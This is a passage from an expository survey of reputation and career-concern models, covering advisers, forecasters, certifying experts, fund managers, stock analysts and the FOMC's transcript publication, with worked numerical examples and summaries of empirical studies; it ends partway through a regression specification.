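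Now suppose that on 1% of days the market has only fresh fish, and on another 1% only cheap fish. An honest chef sometimes has to announce fresh fish, so a customer who hears that promise can no longer rule out that he is honest. If she still stays home, she must think it fairly likely that he will break his word, so his reputation rises when he keeps it. As in the original payoff bound, this can happen only a limited number of times before customers trust him. In this example, a patient chef earns at least about 0.46 in every equilibrium.

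In the 2022 version, the player may also make a promise and then discover that it is impossible to keep. Fudenberg and colleagues cite the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, which promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with workers, then lost those profits to its foreign operations. The result still holds if players usually know what they can deliver when they make a promise.

It can fail, though, if customers see the full history of what the player promised and did. An opportunist then has to keep his promises and also make the same kinds of promises an honest type would. If the two types have different costs, the promises that make him look honest may not be the ones that earn him the most.

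### Acting at the right time

Some reputations depend on circumstances that outsiders cannot see. A country that wants to deter attacks needs a reputation for fighting back when a neighbour attacks and staying peaceful otherwise. Its neighbours may know how often it has fought but not whether it had detected an attack each time. If they think it fights at random, they will not expect attacking to make a fight more likely, so the risk of a fight will not deter them.

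Luo and Wolitzky show that neighbours can infer from how often the country fights whether it is retaliating, if they know when it would prefer to fight. Suppose that fighting lowers the country's payoff by 0.3 when it has detected an attack and by 0.8 when it has not. A country that was going to fight a given number of times would save its fights for detected attacks. Neighbours who see it fight as often as a country that only retaliates would therefore conclude that it is retaliating, and a patient country can secure its commitment payoff. If fighting instead lowered its payoff less when it had not detected an attack, neighbours would conclude that it was not retaliating. The country could then earn little more than it would if they always attacked, provided they thought commitment types were rare.

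In general, the desired rule must be the player's single best way to match a given mix of actions to a given mix of circumstances. If actions and circumstances each have a natural order, and the player gains more from a higher action when circumstances are higher, every rule that assigns higher actions to higher circumstances meets this condition. Any other commitment type that would produce the same frequencies by acting at random must also be absent, or unlikely enough compared with the type that follows the rule.

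Ordinary cheap talk does not meet the condition, because a sender who loses nothing by lying doesn't care which message goes with which fact. Suppose a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is more likely than innocence. If the prosecutor could commit to a rule, he would recommend convicting all 30 guilty defendants and just under 30 innocent ones. But a judge who sees only how often the prosecutor recommends conviction cannot tell whether those recommendations include the guilty defendants.

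Luo and Wolitzky show that a small cost of lying is enough to make a prosecutor credible to a judge. If recommending the conviction of an innocent person bothers the prosecutor even slightly, he will choose guilty defendants first. The judge can then infer from the prosecutor's record that slightly more than half of the people he recommends convicting are guilty. This reputation is enough for the judge to follow his recommendations, but it doesn't make them truthful, since almost half of the people he gets convicted are innocent.

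In the 2024 version of their article, Luo and Wolitzky add that the same approach works in an infinitely repeated version of Morris's game. In that game, an adviser with a small cost of lying can secure the commitment payoff if some advisers are committed to the best rule.

### When nobody is committed

The assumption that some sellers never give in to temptation may seem unrealistic. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) instead studies a repeated game in which every seller would gain by cheating a buyer who trusts her. A trusted seller earns 1 from low effort and 1 minus her cost from high effort. Her cost never changes, and only she knows it. Each buyer decides whether to trust her after seeing what happened in earlier sales.

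Suppose a buyer needs at least a 50% chance of high effort, and the seller's cost is either 0.2 or 0.6. If buyers knew her cost was 0.6, she could earn at most 0.40 per period, no matter how patient she was. If they think it might be 0.2, a patient seller with the higher cost can earn up to about 0.62. This limit depends on the lowest cost buyers consider possible, but not on how likely they think it is. A seller whose cost really is 0.2 can earn at most 0.80, the same as if buyers knew her cost.

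The high-cost seller can earn more than 0.40 only by cheating some of the buyers who trust her, and each time she cheats, she reveals something about her cost. In the equilibria Pei constructed, buyers learn slowly because the low-cost seller sometimes cheats as well. The high-cost seller can therefore build trust, exploit it and rebuild it. Eventually the buyers stop learning, and she can no longer profit from their uncertainty.

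These are the best equilibria for the seller, but she cannot be sure of reaching any of them. In another equilibrium, buyers never trust her and she earns nothing. Adding commitment types would not rule out this equilibrium because buyers who stay away never see what she would have done, as in the mechanic's case.

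## Advisers judged over many rounds

An adviser who reports only once may hide a contrary opinion because the expected answer is more likely to be right. If the same client judges her for years, she may do better by reporting that opinion. But repetition can also make advice worse, depending on what each round reveals and what the adviser wants.

### Why a contrary opinion can pay in the long run

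*Will truth out?* (Klein and Mylovanov, 2017) studies an adviser who wants to appear competent, and shows that a long horizon can give her a reason to report her true opinion. An earlier version, *Should the Flatterers be Avoided?* (Klein and Mylovanov, 2011), assumes that she simply wants to keep her job and that neither she nor the client initially knows how good she is.

For example, an adviser might predict each round whether a different share will rise, and each share has a 90% chance of rising. Half of all advisers are competent and always get a correct signal, while the rest get one 60% of the time. A client who expects advisers to report their signals honestly dismisses an adviser after one wrong call, because only an incompetent adviser could have made it.

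In the first round, 260 of every 1,000 advisers get a signal that the share will fall. It does fall for 80 of them, 50 competent and 30 incompetent, and rises for the other 180, all incompetent. An adviser with this signal therefore has a 31% chance of keeping her job if she says "fall" and a 69% chance if she says "rise". If she cared only about the next round, she would say "rise".

However, an adviser who keeps her job by hiding her signal learns that the signal was wrong, which means she is incompetent. Her best plan is then to say "rise" every time, which keeps her employed for only about 10 more rounds on average. A competent adviser who tells the truth is never dismissed. Over 34 further rounds, honesty would give the 260 advisers about 1,775 rounds of work in total, compared with 1,750 for saying "rise". With fewer rounds left, hiding the signal gives them more work.

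The temptation also fades with experience. After three correct honest reports, an adviser can be confident enough in her ability to believe that a contrary signal is more likely to be right than wrong. She would then report it even if only one round remained.

Klein and Mylovanov find that the incentive problem vanishes when three conditions hold. The adviser must be patient, because the reward for honesty is a long career. In the example, she needs a discount factor above about 0.96 even if the career never ends. The horizon must also be long enough for that career to outweigh the immediate risk. Finally, competent advisers must be very accurate. If they were right only 90% of the time, honesty would produce as many mistakes as always saying "rise". Even an adviser who is right 99% of the time has only a 71% chance of getting through 34 rounds without an error, so the accuracy required depends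 on the horizon and the discount factor.

If competent advisers are never wrong but the horizon is shorter, the best equilibrium in the 2011 version begins with a grace period in which the adviser privately learns about her own quality. This helps her judge later whether to trust a contrary opinion.

### When every expert answers the same question

In the example, each round brings a new question, so the record builds up evidence about the adviser. Ottaviani and Sørensen instead consider experts who answer the same question in turn. Each hears the earlier reports, and nobody learns the true answer until everyone has spoken. As the reports accumulate, they provide more evidence about the answer, which makes a contrary report harder to believe.

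Suppose the answer is equally likely to be "up" or "down", average ability is 0.5 and signals vary in strength. The first expert can report the direction of her signal, which is right 62.5% of the time. If she says "up", the public probability of "up" rises to 0.625. A second expert with the same average ability can convey information about her signal only if that probability is between 0.493 and 0.507. Since 0.625 is outside this range, she says "up" whatever her signal, and so does everyone after her. A client who listens to 101 experts is therefore still right only 62.5% of the time. If all 101 had honestly reported the direction of their signals, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

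Learning usually takes longer to stop than this, but Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that it stops after a finite number of informative reports. The proof assumes that experts' average ability, and the information in each informative report, stay above some minimum. It also assumes that experts don't know their own ability. If they knew it perfectly, an informative equilibrium would always exist. An expert who advises many times moves towards this case, because her reports convey only part of what she knows and she gradually learns more about her own ability than her clients do.

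Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that a better expert's reports are not always more useful. This is a problem for models with more than two rounds, which usually assume that clients pay more for an expert with a better reputation. In one example, an "up" from an expert with an average ability of 0.49 raises the probability slightly more than an "up" from an expert with 0.50, because the weaker expert needs a stronger signal before she says it. A client whose decision depends on that difference would pay only for the weaker expert.

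These models fix the order of speakers. Smirnov and Starkov (2019), in *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, instead let a forecaster who knows his own competence choose when to speak. They find that earlier reports are more credible, but that any report hurts the forecaster's reputation in the short run.

### When a strong reputation weakens honesty

A client may trust an adviser's competence so much that one piece of bad advice would not change her mind. *Too good to be truthful* (Schottmüller, 2016) shows why such an adviser may lose his job. In each round, he recommends one of several options. One suits the client and one pays him a bonus, and these are usually different. He knows whether he is competent and which option pays the bonus. The client learns only whether the recommended option suited her, and she can dismiss him at any time.

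In Schottmüller's example there are three options. A competent adviser's best guess is right 90% of the time, while an incompetent adviser's recommendation is right a third of the time whatever he does. The client's alternative to keeping the adviser is worth slightly more to her than incompetent advice. The equilibrium depends on his reputation for competence:

| Reputation | A competent adviser | The client |
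|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | Recommends the bonus option | Dismisses him |
| 0.35 to 0.75 | Recommends the best option | Keeps him |
| Above 0.75 | Often recommends the bonus option | Sometimes dismisses him after bad advice |

If the adviser's reputation is 0.75 and the client expects honesty, one bad recommendation lowers it to 0.31 and he loses his job, so he gives his best advice. At a reputation of 0.95, the same mistake would lower it only to 0.74. If the client dismissed him only when she thought he was incompetent, he could safely take the bonus every time. To keep him honest, she must sometimes dismiss him for bad advice even though she still thinks he is competent.

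This threat achieves little. It is credible only if she gains nothing by keeping him, so his advice must be just good enough to match her alternative. When she is almost sure he is competent, his recommendations suit her about 34% of the time, barely better than a random choice.

Schottmüller proves that in every equilibrium there are reputations arbitrarily close to 1 at which the client dismisses the adviser with a probability that does not shrink to zero. The expected length of the relationship also has a finite upper limit that does not depend on the adviser's reputation. This limit is more than 10^190 rounds in the example, but in Schottmüller's simulations a competent adviser lasts fewer than seven rounds on average.

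The adviser loses from this too. If he could commit to honesty, he would keep his job and still collect the bonus in the one-third of rounds when the bonus option is also the best one. This would be worth more to him than his equilibrium payoff at any reputation. But the client cannot see his private information, so she cannot check whether he is keeping that promise.

A long but finite horizon would not help here. In the last round the adviser would always recommend the bonus option, so the client would dismiss him before it. He would then have no reason to be honest in the second-to-last round, and so on back to the first. Removing the bonus would solve the problem. Schottmüller cites a 2003 settlement with US regulators that stopped ten investment banks from tying analysts' pay to investment banking business, though analysts continued to earn trading commissions.

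### When advice determines whether anyone learns

Clients in these models eventually find out whether the advice was good. But if a project goes ahead only when an expert recommends it, she can avoid being judged by staying silent. Camara and Dupuis (2023), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, study how an expert can use her prediction to limit what the public learns about the outcome. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026), in *Endogenous Vindication*, study an expert who can do this while advising an endless series of clients.

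Suppose an engineer must certify a project before a client can start it. Able engineers assess projects correctly 80% of the time and other engineers 60% of the time, and nobody knows which kind she is. If she certifies the project, the client decides how much effort to put in. More effort makes a good project more likely to succeed, while a bad one always fails. The engineer wants her clients to do well, but she also cares about her future income and dislikes risk. If she withholds the certificate, nobody learns anything and her reputation stays the same.

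Lukyanov and Vlasova's main theorem is that making effort easier for clients can lead an adviser to stop certifying projects altogether, although one might expect her to certify more. Suppose her reputation is 0.50 and clients put in enough effort for half of good projects to succeed. A success raises her reputation to 0.57, while a failure lowers it only to 0.46 because the client may be to blame. If effort becomes easier and 80% of good projects succeed, a success still raises her reputation to 0.57, but a failure lowers it to 0.41. Her expected reputation is 0.50 in both cases, but its variance more than doubles when effort is easier.

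If she dislikes risk enough and cares enough about her career, she now withholds the certificate. Since withholding it reveals nothing, she faces the same choice next time and never certifies a project again. Her clients end up worse off, even though every project would have become more productive. Lower set-up costs cannot have this effect, because they do not change what a failure reveals.

Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that such cases exist at every discount factor, but do not claim that these cases are common. The result depends on the engineer's risk aversion. If the value she placed on her reputation rose in proportion to it, she would release every certificate that a client was willing to act on.

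Stronger career concerns can also reduce learning even if costs don't change, because they shrink the range of reputations at which the engineer is willing to give advice. Suppose effort has its original, higher cost and an able engineer starts with a reputation of 0.80. If she gives advice only while her reputation is at least 0.50, the model's formulas imply a 21% to 25% chance that she eventually stops for good. If stronger career concerns raise that threshold to 0.70, the chance rises to between 48% and 58%. A less able engineer is certain to stop eventually with either threshold.

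Occasional public reports on an able engineer's other work would eventually reveal her ability and lead her to resume giving advice. But if such reports appeared in only 1% of rounds, she would take at least 100 rounds on average to certify another project, and her clients would lose the benefits of her advice in the meantime.

### Avoiding a strong test

The adviser in *Reputation without a Control Group* keeps giving advice, but she influences how closely others can check it. She warns project teams that the ordinary method may not be enough. If a team uses the ordinary method anyway, it tests her warning, because the project fails exactly when she was right. If the team instead uses a more expensive method that always succeeds, the only evidence about her comes from an outside assessment, and that happens 1% of the time.

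The more a team trusts the adviser, the more inclined it is to choose the expensive method. The ordinary method is slightly cheaper for a trained team, one that has learned it by watching the previous team, so a trained team needs more trust in the adviser before it switches. In the worked example, untrained teams switch to the expensive method once her reputation reaches 0.33, and trained teams switch at 0.40.

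Her reputation starts at 0.31, and the first team is trained. It uses the ordinary method and the project fails, which confirms her warning and raises her reputation to 0.36. The next team is also trained and so would test her again, so she withholds its project even though the project is worth doing. Because nobody uses the ordinary method in that round, the following team cannot learn it. Her reputation is still 0.36, but this team chooses the expensive method, so she resumes her advice.

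The main theorem gives conditions for an equilibrium with this pattern, and the article verifies them for the example and nearby values. It doesn't show that other equilibria behave in the same way. Each gain in reputation is worth less to the adviser than the one before, so she dislikes large swings and avoids strong tests. Her dislike of being tested only partly explains the interruption, because she would rather release the project straight away if the next team could keep its predecessor's know-how during a pause.

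A less able adviser eventually loses this protection. Outside assessments produce a finding about once in 100 projects, and 60% of findings are unfavourable to her. Her reputation falls far enough for strong tests to resume once unfavourable findings outnumber favourable ones by one. This takes five findings on average, or 500 projects.

### Showing a forecaster a colleague's opinion

Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, asks whether a forecaster should see a colleague's forecast before revising her own. Two experts, who each know their own ability, forecast the same yes-or-no event, receive new evidence and forecast again. A platform can show one of them the other's first forecast before she revises. The decision maker eventually sees every forecast, and each expert's pay depends on her reputation once the outcome is known.

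In the article's example, 40% of experts are able. A less able expert's first signal is right 55% of the time and her second 62.5%, while an able expert's are right 82.5% and 95% of the time. If everyone followed their newer evidence, an expert's reputation would end up as follows:

| | Final forecast right | Final forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast right | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| First forecast wrong | 0.28 | 0.03 |

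When a less able expert's signals conflict, she thinks her first forecast has only a 42% chance of being right. Repeating it still gives her a higher expected reputation than revising it, because repeating gains her 0.49 if the forecast was right, while revising gains her only 0.25 if it was wrong.

In equilibrium, less able experts repeat themselves only some of the time, because repetition becomes less impressive when more of them do it. They do so in 22% to 25% of such conflicts if they learn nothing about their colleague's forecast, and in 53% to 55% if they learn that the colleague agreed with them.

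Lukyanov's main theorem gives conditions under which the most accurate policy reveals some agreements and no disagreements before the revision. In the example, the platform reveals about 71% of agreements. A forecaster who hears nothing can then infer that there is about a 74% chance her colleague disagreed, compared with 45% if the platform never revealed anything. That chance is just high enough to make less able forecasters follow their new evidence. Revealing more agreements would only lead more of them to keep their first answer.

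The gains are small. In the example, the policy produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing every forecast, and at least ten more than showing none. The comparison assumes that first forecasts are informative, although in another equilibrium experts ignore their signals.

When the forecaster has only one colleague, the platform must choose at random which agreements to reveal. If it revealed them all, she would know that silence meant a disagreement. The platform doesn't need to randomize if she has two colleagues. It can tell her whenever both agree with her, because if it says nothing, she cannot tell whether one or both disagree.

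The best policy also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If missing an event is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, showing forecasters nothing is better than the policy that maximises accuracy. The decision maker then takes precautions unless all four forecasts say "no", and revealing agreements makes forecasters more likely to repeat a mistaken "no".

### Early, late and very patient play

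The table compares these models with those from earlier sections.

| Model | What is uncertain | Who knows it | What the evaluator sees | Early play | Late play | Very patient play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager choosing effort | Ability | Nobody | Output | Works hard if employers know little about her | Effort fades, or settles if ability drifts | Long-run effort is nearly efficient if ability drifts |
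| Queue of experts on one question | Ability and the answer | Nobody | All reports, then the answer | Reports are informative | Experts copy earlier reports | Does not apply, as each speaks once |
| Adviser who wants to keep her job | Ability | Nobody at first | Reports and outcomes | Tempted to conform | Honest after a good record | Honest if the horizon is long and competent advisers rarely err |
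| Adviser with a bonus | Ability | The adviser | Whether the advice suited | Honest at a middling reputation | Less honest at a high reputation, and at risk of dismissal | The relationship may last longer |
| Adviser suspected of bias | Motives | The adviser | Reports and outcomes | May hide a suspect truth | Honest in the last round if well-meaning | May still hide it |
| Chef with a published record | Whether he is committed | The chef | His actions, even without customers | Can build a reputation by copying the committed type | A false reputation fades if the record is noisy | Earns at least about his commitment payoff |
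| Mechanic suspected of bias | Motives | The mechanic | Repairs, only if hired | Avoids a suspect repair | Customers stay away | Earns almost nothing |
| Engineer certifying projects | Ability | Nobody | Outcomes of certified projects | Certifies if her reputation is high enough | May stop for good | May still stop for good |
| Adviser to project teams | Ability | Nobody | Strong or weak evidence, depending on the method | Accepts a strong test | Withholds a project, then faces weak tests | Not settled by the example |
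| Forecasters who can revise | Ability | Each forecaster | Both forecasts and the outcome | Honest first forecast | Less able ones repeat themselves too often | Does not apply, with only two rounds |

A long horizon helps the adviser who wants to keep her job because she can keep it only by being right. The adviser with a bonus also gains from giving bad advice, so he needs a reason to resist in every round. Once his reputation is secure, he has little reason to resist, much as Holmström's manager has little reason to work hard when employers are nearly sure of her ability.

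The chef, the mechanic and the engineer differ mainly in what happens to their records when trust is low. The chef's record keeps growing, the mechanic's stops because motorists stay away, and the engineer's stops because she chooses to stay silent. Reports on her other work help as the chef's inspector does, by producing evidence that does not depend on anyone's trust or willingness to be tested.

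Nobody knows the engineer's ability or the manager's. The manager is indifferent to risk and produces output every period, so she is judged whether or not she wants to be. The engineer can choose not to be judged, and she does so only because she dislikes swings in her future income.

Knowing one's own ability has different effects in different models. Some experts in a queue would contradict the crowd if they knew they were able, because they would trust their own signals more. The adviser with a bonus can tell when his reputation is strong enough to survive bad advice. Among forecasters who can revise, the able follow their new evidence, while the less able repeat their first answer because consistency makes them look able.

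## Evidence from careers and from changes in disclosure rules

Researchers who study real careers can see forecasts, portfolios, pay and dismissals, but they almost never see the private information behind them. They can therefore rarely tell directly whether someone reported that information truthfully.

### Why truthfulness is hard to measure

Suppose everyone expects growth of 2% and a forecaster announces 2.5%. She may have had a signal of 3% and honestly given it half the weight. She may have had a signal of 4%, thought it unreliable, and given it only a quarter of the weight. Or she may have had a reliable signal of 4%, believed that growth would be 3%, and announced 2.5% to look well informed. She misreports only in the third case, but the published number is the same in all three.

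With many forecasts, outcomes can help show whether forecasters are honest. If they are, growth will on average differ from the consensus by as much as their forecasts do. If they all shade their forecasts towards the consensus like the third forecaster, growth will average 3% when they announce 2.5%, which is twice as far from the consensus of 2%. If they exaggerate, as in a forecasting contest, growth will differ from the consensus by less than their forecasts do. Chen and Jiang used a similar test on forecasts of company earnings in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*. They found that analysts on average give their private information too much weight, especially when their forecasts are more favourable than the consensus. The average analyst therefore seems to exaggerate, whereas the simplest models of reputation predict shading towards the consensus.

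But an overconfident analyst would produce the same pattern while reporting exactly what she believes. A forecaster can also pass the test while withholding information. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's two-message equilibrium, forecasts were right on average but left out much of what the forecasters knew.

Most field studies test whether people with a lot to gain from reputation behave differently from people with little to gain. They usually compare younger people with older ones, because employers know less about the young, and the young have more years left to benefit from a good reputation. But other things also change with age. If older forecasters have better information, their honest forecasts will be further from the consensus. Older forecasters have also kept their jobs, so they may differ from younger ones who will soon lose theirs.

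### Executive pay near retirement

Gibbons and Murphy's model predicts that pay should depend more on results as retirement approaches, because bonuses have to replace the weakening career incentive. Gibbons and Murphy tested this on chief executives in *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (1991), the working paper behind their 1992 article. In large US companies, a given percentage change in the company's stock-market value went with a larger percentage change in pay when the executive was close to leaving. Paul Gompers and Josh Lerner later found a similar pattern among venture capitalists.

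The finding fits the model, but it is indirect evidence because it concerns how boards set pay, not how hard executives work. In the model, the bonus rate also rises because the worker faces less risk late in her career, so the rise does not measure how much incentive reputation had provided.

Other theories predict the same pattern. In Caruana and Celentani's model, reputation distorts the choice of projects and effort plays no part, but pay still follows performance more closely in a manager's last period. Early in a career, the firm has to compensate managers for the damage that poor results do to their reputations, which weakens the link between pay and performance, but in the last period there is no such damage to offset.

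Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, cite contrary evidence from a 1990 study by Lawrence Kahn and Peter Sherer. Among managers in one industrial company, bonuses depended more on performance evaluations for those with less seniority. Chevalier and Ellison add that this could also be consistent with career concerns. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole had shown that bonuses and career incentives can reinforce each other instead of acting as substitutes, depending on how ability and effort combine. If either pattern can fit some version of the theory, pay data alone provide a weak test of it.

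### Young fund managers

Chevalier and Ellison studied dismissals and investment choices instead of pay. They followed 453 managers who each had sole charge of an American growth or growth-and-income fund between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as "terminated" if he left the fund and then either disappeared from the industry database or managed less money elsewhere. The termination rate was 15.5% a year.

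Underperforming the market by ten percentage points raised the chance of termination by about 7 percentage points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by about 14 points for a manager ten years younger. This fits Holmström's account of how employers learn about ability. Older managers have also survived earlier rounds of selection, so one bad year may still leave their reputations above the level at which a firm would replace them.

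Among managers under 45, each percentage point below the market raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 percentage points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only about 0.3. Suppose a young manager makes a bet that is equally likely to beat or trail the market by five points. By these estimates, losing the bet raises his chance of termination by 8.6 points and winning lowers it by 1.6, so on average the bet makes his job less safe. Older managers showed no such asymmetry.

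Chevalier and Ellison also found that, among managers with similar returns, young managers were more likely to lose their jobs if their funds were unusual. One of their measures was how far a fund's mix of industries differed from that of similar funds. For a 35-year-old who trailed the market, a one-standard-deviation increase in this measure raised the chance of termination by 4.5 percentage points. If he beat the market, the estimate was 2 points and not statistically significant. For a 45-year-old, the estimates were 2.7 points if he trailed the market and 0.4 points if he beat it.

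Younger managers' behavior was consistent with these incentives. Managers ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the typical fund's, while those ten years older than average took about 7% more of the risk that comes from departing from the overall market.

The pattern has other possible explanations. Older managers may be harder to remove, whatever their employers think of their ability. Fund companies may also fire managers to please investors, without believing that any manager can pick shares. Chevalier and Ellison found some support for this second explanation, because replacing a manager after a bad year may cut the resulting outflow of investors' money by about half. They point out that managers have the same reason to invest carefully whatever the cause of the firings. The cause matters for the theory, however, because neither alternative involves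 employers learning about ability.

Some of the terminations may also have been voluntary. Only four of the 98 managers who disappeared from the database were over 60, so retirement explains few of the departures. But some managers could have left for better jobs that the database did not cover.

*Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options*, which tests a model on US mutual funds, finds that new managers favour short-term investments because these reveal their skill sooner. If the results are bad, they can leave the industry, which limits their losses. A young manager may therefore want employers to judge him quickly, yet still cautiously avoid an unusual-looking portfolio.

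### Accuracy and optimism among stock analysts

Employers can check a stock analyst's forecasts of company earnings within months. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) compared analysts who had been forecasting for at least three years with less experienced ones. The less experienced analysts were more likely to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them for bold forecasts, even when their accuracy was the same.

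The second result agrees with Scharfstein and Stein's theory that disagreement itself looks bad. Like the young fund managers, young analysts seemed to respond to the risk by keeping their forecasts closer to the consensus. But they also tended to publish after older analysts, so they may simply have learned from the forecasts they read first.

Leaving the profession is a crude measure of failure, since an analyst may leave for a better job. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, instead followed moves between brokerage firms. Their data cover about 12,000 analysts and 600 firms from 1983 to 2000. They used a magazine's poll of investors to class ten firms as high-status each year. They ranked each analyst's accuracy against others covering the same company, so that nobody gained from covering companies that were easy to predict.

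| Analysts compared with others | Move to a lower-status firm | Move to a higher-status firm |
|---|---|---|
| Very inaccurate | 62% more likely | Less likely |
| Very accurate | No clear difference | 52% more likely |
| Very often above the consensus, at equal accuracy | 38% less likely | 90% more likely |

In a typical year, only about 2.7% of experienced analysts at lower-status firms moved to a high-status one, so the 90% increase for optimists amounts to about 2.5 percentage points. That is still a large reward for optimism, which does not improve accuracy.

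Analysts' optimism helps brokerage firms sell shares and win business from the companies the analysts cover. The press made a famous example of Merrill Lynch. Jonathan Cohen, who used traditional valuation methods for technology shares, left the firm, and it replaced him with Henry Blodget, who was more willing to accept companies' own projections. Hong and Kubik found that accuracy mattered less, and optimism more, to the careers of analysts who covered companies whose shares their firms had recently helped sell to the public. Both differences were only weakly significant.

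They also report that accuracy mattered less and optimism more in the late 1990s. The evidence for this is weaker than the article's summary suggests. In the main estimates, the change in the penalty for inaccuracy is significant only at the 10% level, and the change in the reward for optimism is not significant.

Inaccurate forecasts made analysts more likely to move down, except for the sixty or so a year whom investors had voted the best in their industries. This result is similar to the case of the adviser whose reputation is too good for him to stay honest. Employers may have been so sure of these analysts' ability that a run of bad forecasts hardly changed their minds, and they may also have valued them mainly for the clients they attracted.

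Analysts can also benefit from optimism in ways other than promoting shares. Ke and Yu (2006) studied analysts who begin with optimistic forecasts and turn pessimistic just before a company reports its earnings, which lets the company announce a pleasant surprise. These analysts made more accurate forecasts than others, and their employers were less likely to fire them. Ke and Yu suggest that flattering a company's managers gives analysts better access to information. If so, bias can raise accuracy, and wanting a reputation for accuracy would not discourage it.

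None of the models of expert advice fits these careers neatly, because most of them assume that the evaluator wants good information. An analyst has at least two evaluators. Investors want accuracy, while her employer also wants to sell shares and needs investors to trust her only enough to act on her forecasts. Stronger career concerns could therefore make her more or less honest, depending on whose opinion matters more to her next job.

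### Forecasters who grow bolder

Economists who forecast national growth also move away from the consensus as they get older. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont studied the forecasts that *Business Week* collected from professional economists. For every ten years of experience, their growth forecasts differed from the consensus by an extra 0.22 percentage points, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. This is noticeable when growth is often only 2% or 3% a year.

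The older forecasters were also less accurate, which helps to rule out the possibility that they strayed from the consensus because they had better information. Lamont concluded that forecasters were trying to influence what others thought of their ability.

Most of the increase in boldness over forecasters' careers came from 11 people who founded firms named after themselves. Forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little. Lamont explained that owners of such eponymous firms want publicity, and a radical forecast attracts more of it. This fits the theory of forecasting contests better than the idea that people grow bolder once employers know how good they are.

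*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* develops the publicity explanation. In its model, firms pay forecasters partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity they earn by being right. Forecasters with identical information publish different forecasts, because being right along with everyone else attracts little attention. Those whose pay depends most on publicity move furthest from the consensus. Twenty years of growth forecasts from another survey support the model.

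*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test on forecasts that the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects, and the results contradicted his. The paper suggests that a difference in how the two surveys work may explain both sets of results. Anonymity is a plausible explanation, since the Philadelphia survey does not attach names to its forecasts and *Business Week* did. A forecaster cannot win publicity with a radical forecast if nobody knows it is hers. If this is right, forecasters' tendency to grow bolder with age depends on their names being attached to their forecasts.

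### Bold veterans and cautious advisers

Older fund managers and stock analysts, and some older economic forecasters, strayed further from the consensus than younger ones. This seems to contradict the argument that eminent advisers recommend fewer risks because they have more to lose.

The two claims concern different choices, though. A forecaster has to publish a number that everyone will compare with the outcome. The safest number is close to everyone else's, because then she shares the blame if it is wrong. An adviser who recommends against a project may never have her advice compared with an outcome. Researchers could not observe people choosing whether to be judged in any of these studies, so the data cannot show whether senior advisers avoid being judged more often than junior ones do.

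The findings are more of a problem for Prendergast and Stole's theory that people exaggerate when young and resist changing their minds when old, because young fund managers and analysts did the opposite of exaggerating. Chevalier and Ellison suggest that the theory may not suit fund managers because it assumes that people know how good their own information is. If young managers learn this along with their employers, they have no private confidence to show off, and they may become bolder as they gain it.

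The theory also makes a prediction about how people revise their own views, as distinct from how far they stand from others. *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* offers some evidence on this. Analysts whose quarterly forecasts were far from the consensus and proved wrong then revised their full-year forecasts less in the direction of the surprise than analysts who had been close to the consensus. The analysts who had been far from the consensus may have feared that changing course would expose their mistake, as in the theory, or they may have found it hard to admit the mistake to themselves. The study also compares bold analysts with conventional ones, so it does not show that stubbornness increases with age.

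### The Federal Reserve opens its transcripts

Studying changes in disclosure rules avoids some of the problems of comparing people of different ages, because the same people work under the old and new rules. The most studied case is the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. It has 19 members, of whom 12 vote at any one time.

Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept written transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for new ones. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

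Votes are a poor guide to what happened next, because members who disagreed with the chairman, Alan Greenspan, in discussion usually voted with him anyway. Ellen Meade therefore read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded the 1,205 times a member supported Greenspan's proposal or argued for a higher or lower interest rate. Members disagreed about the rate roughly 30% of the time in discussion, while the official dissent rate was 7.5%.

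Meade and David Stasavage used this record in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008) to compare the years before and after the change, and found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. The 2004 working-paper version reports this both for interest rates and for the hints about future policy that the committee agreed at each meeting. In an article for VoxEU, they added that off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions were common before 1993 and that prepared statements became more common afterwards.

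A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new rule from the effects of other changes in the same period. The economy moved from recession to growth, which may have given members less to argue about. President Clinton also appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, who may have discussed things differently.

### Comparing newcomers with veterans

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, tried to separate the effect of publishing transcripts from other influences by testing whether newcomers changed more than veterans. Outsiders know less about a newcomer's expertise, so a published transcript can help or harm her reputation more. A recession or a new style of debate should affect both groups equally, so subtracting one group's change from the other's removes its effect.

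They studied the 19 members who were serving when the news broke, over roughly four years on either side. For each measure y of how member i spoke at meeting t, they estimated

y_it = α_i + δ_t + η × Exp_it + φ × (After_t × Exp_it) + ε_it

Exp is the member's years of work in the Federal Reserve system, and After is 1 once members expected publication and 0 before. α_i captures each member's usual manner of speaking, and δ_t captures what was particular to each meeting. η allows for ordinary effects of experience, and ε_it is what the other terms leave unexplained. The coefficient of interest, φ, is the change in the effect of one more year of experience after the rule changed. It is negative if newcomers increased their use of numbers more than veterans did.

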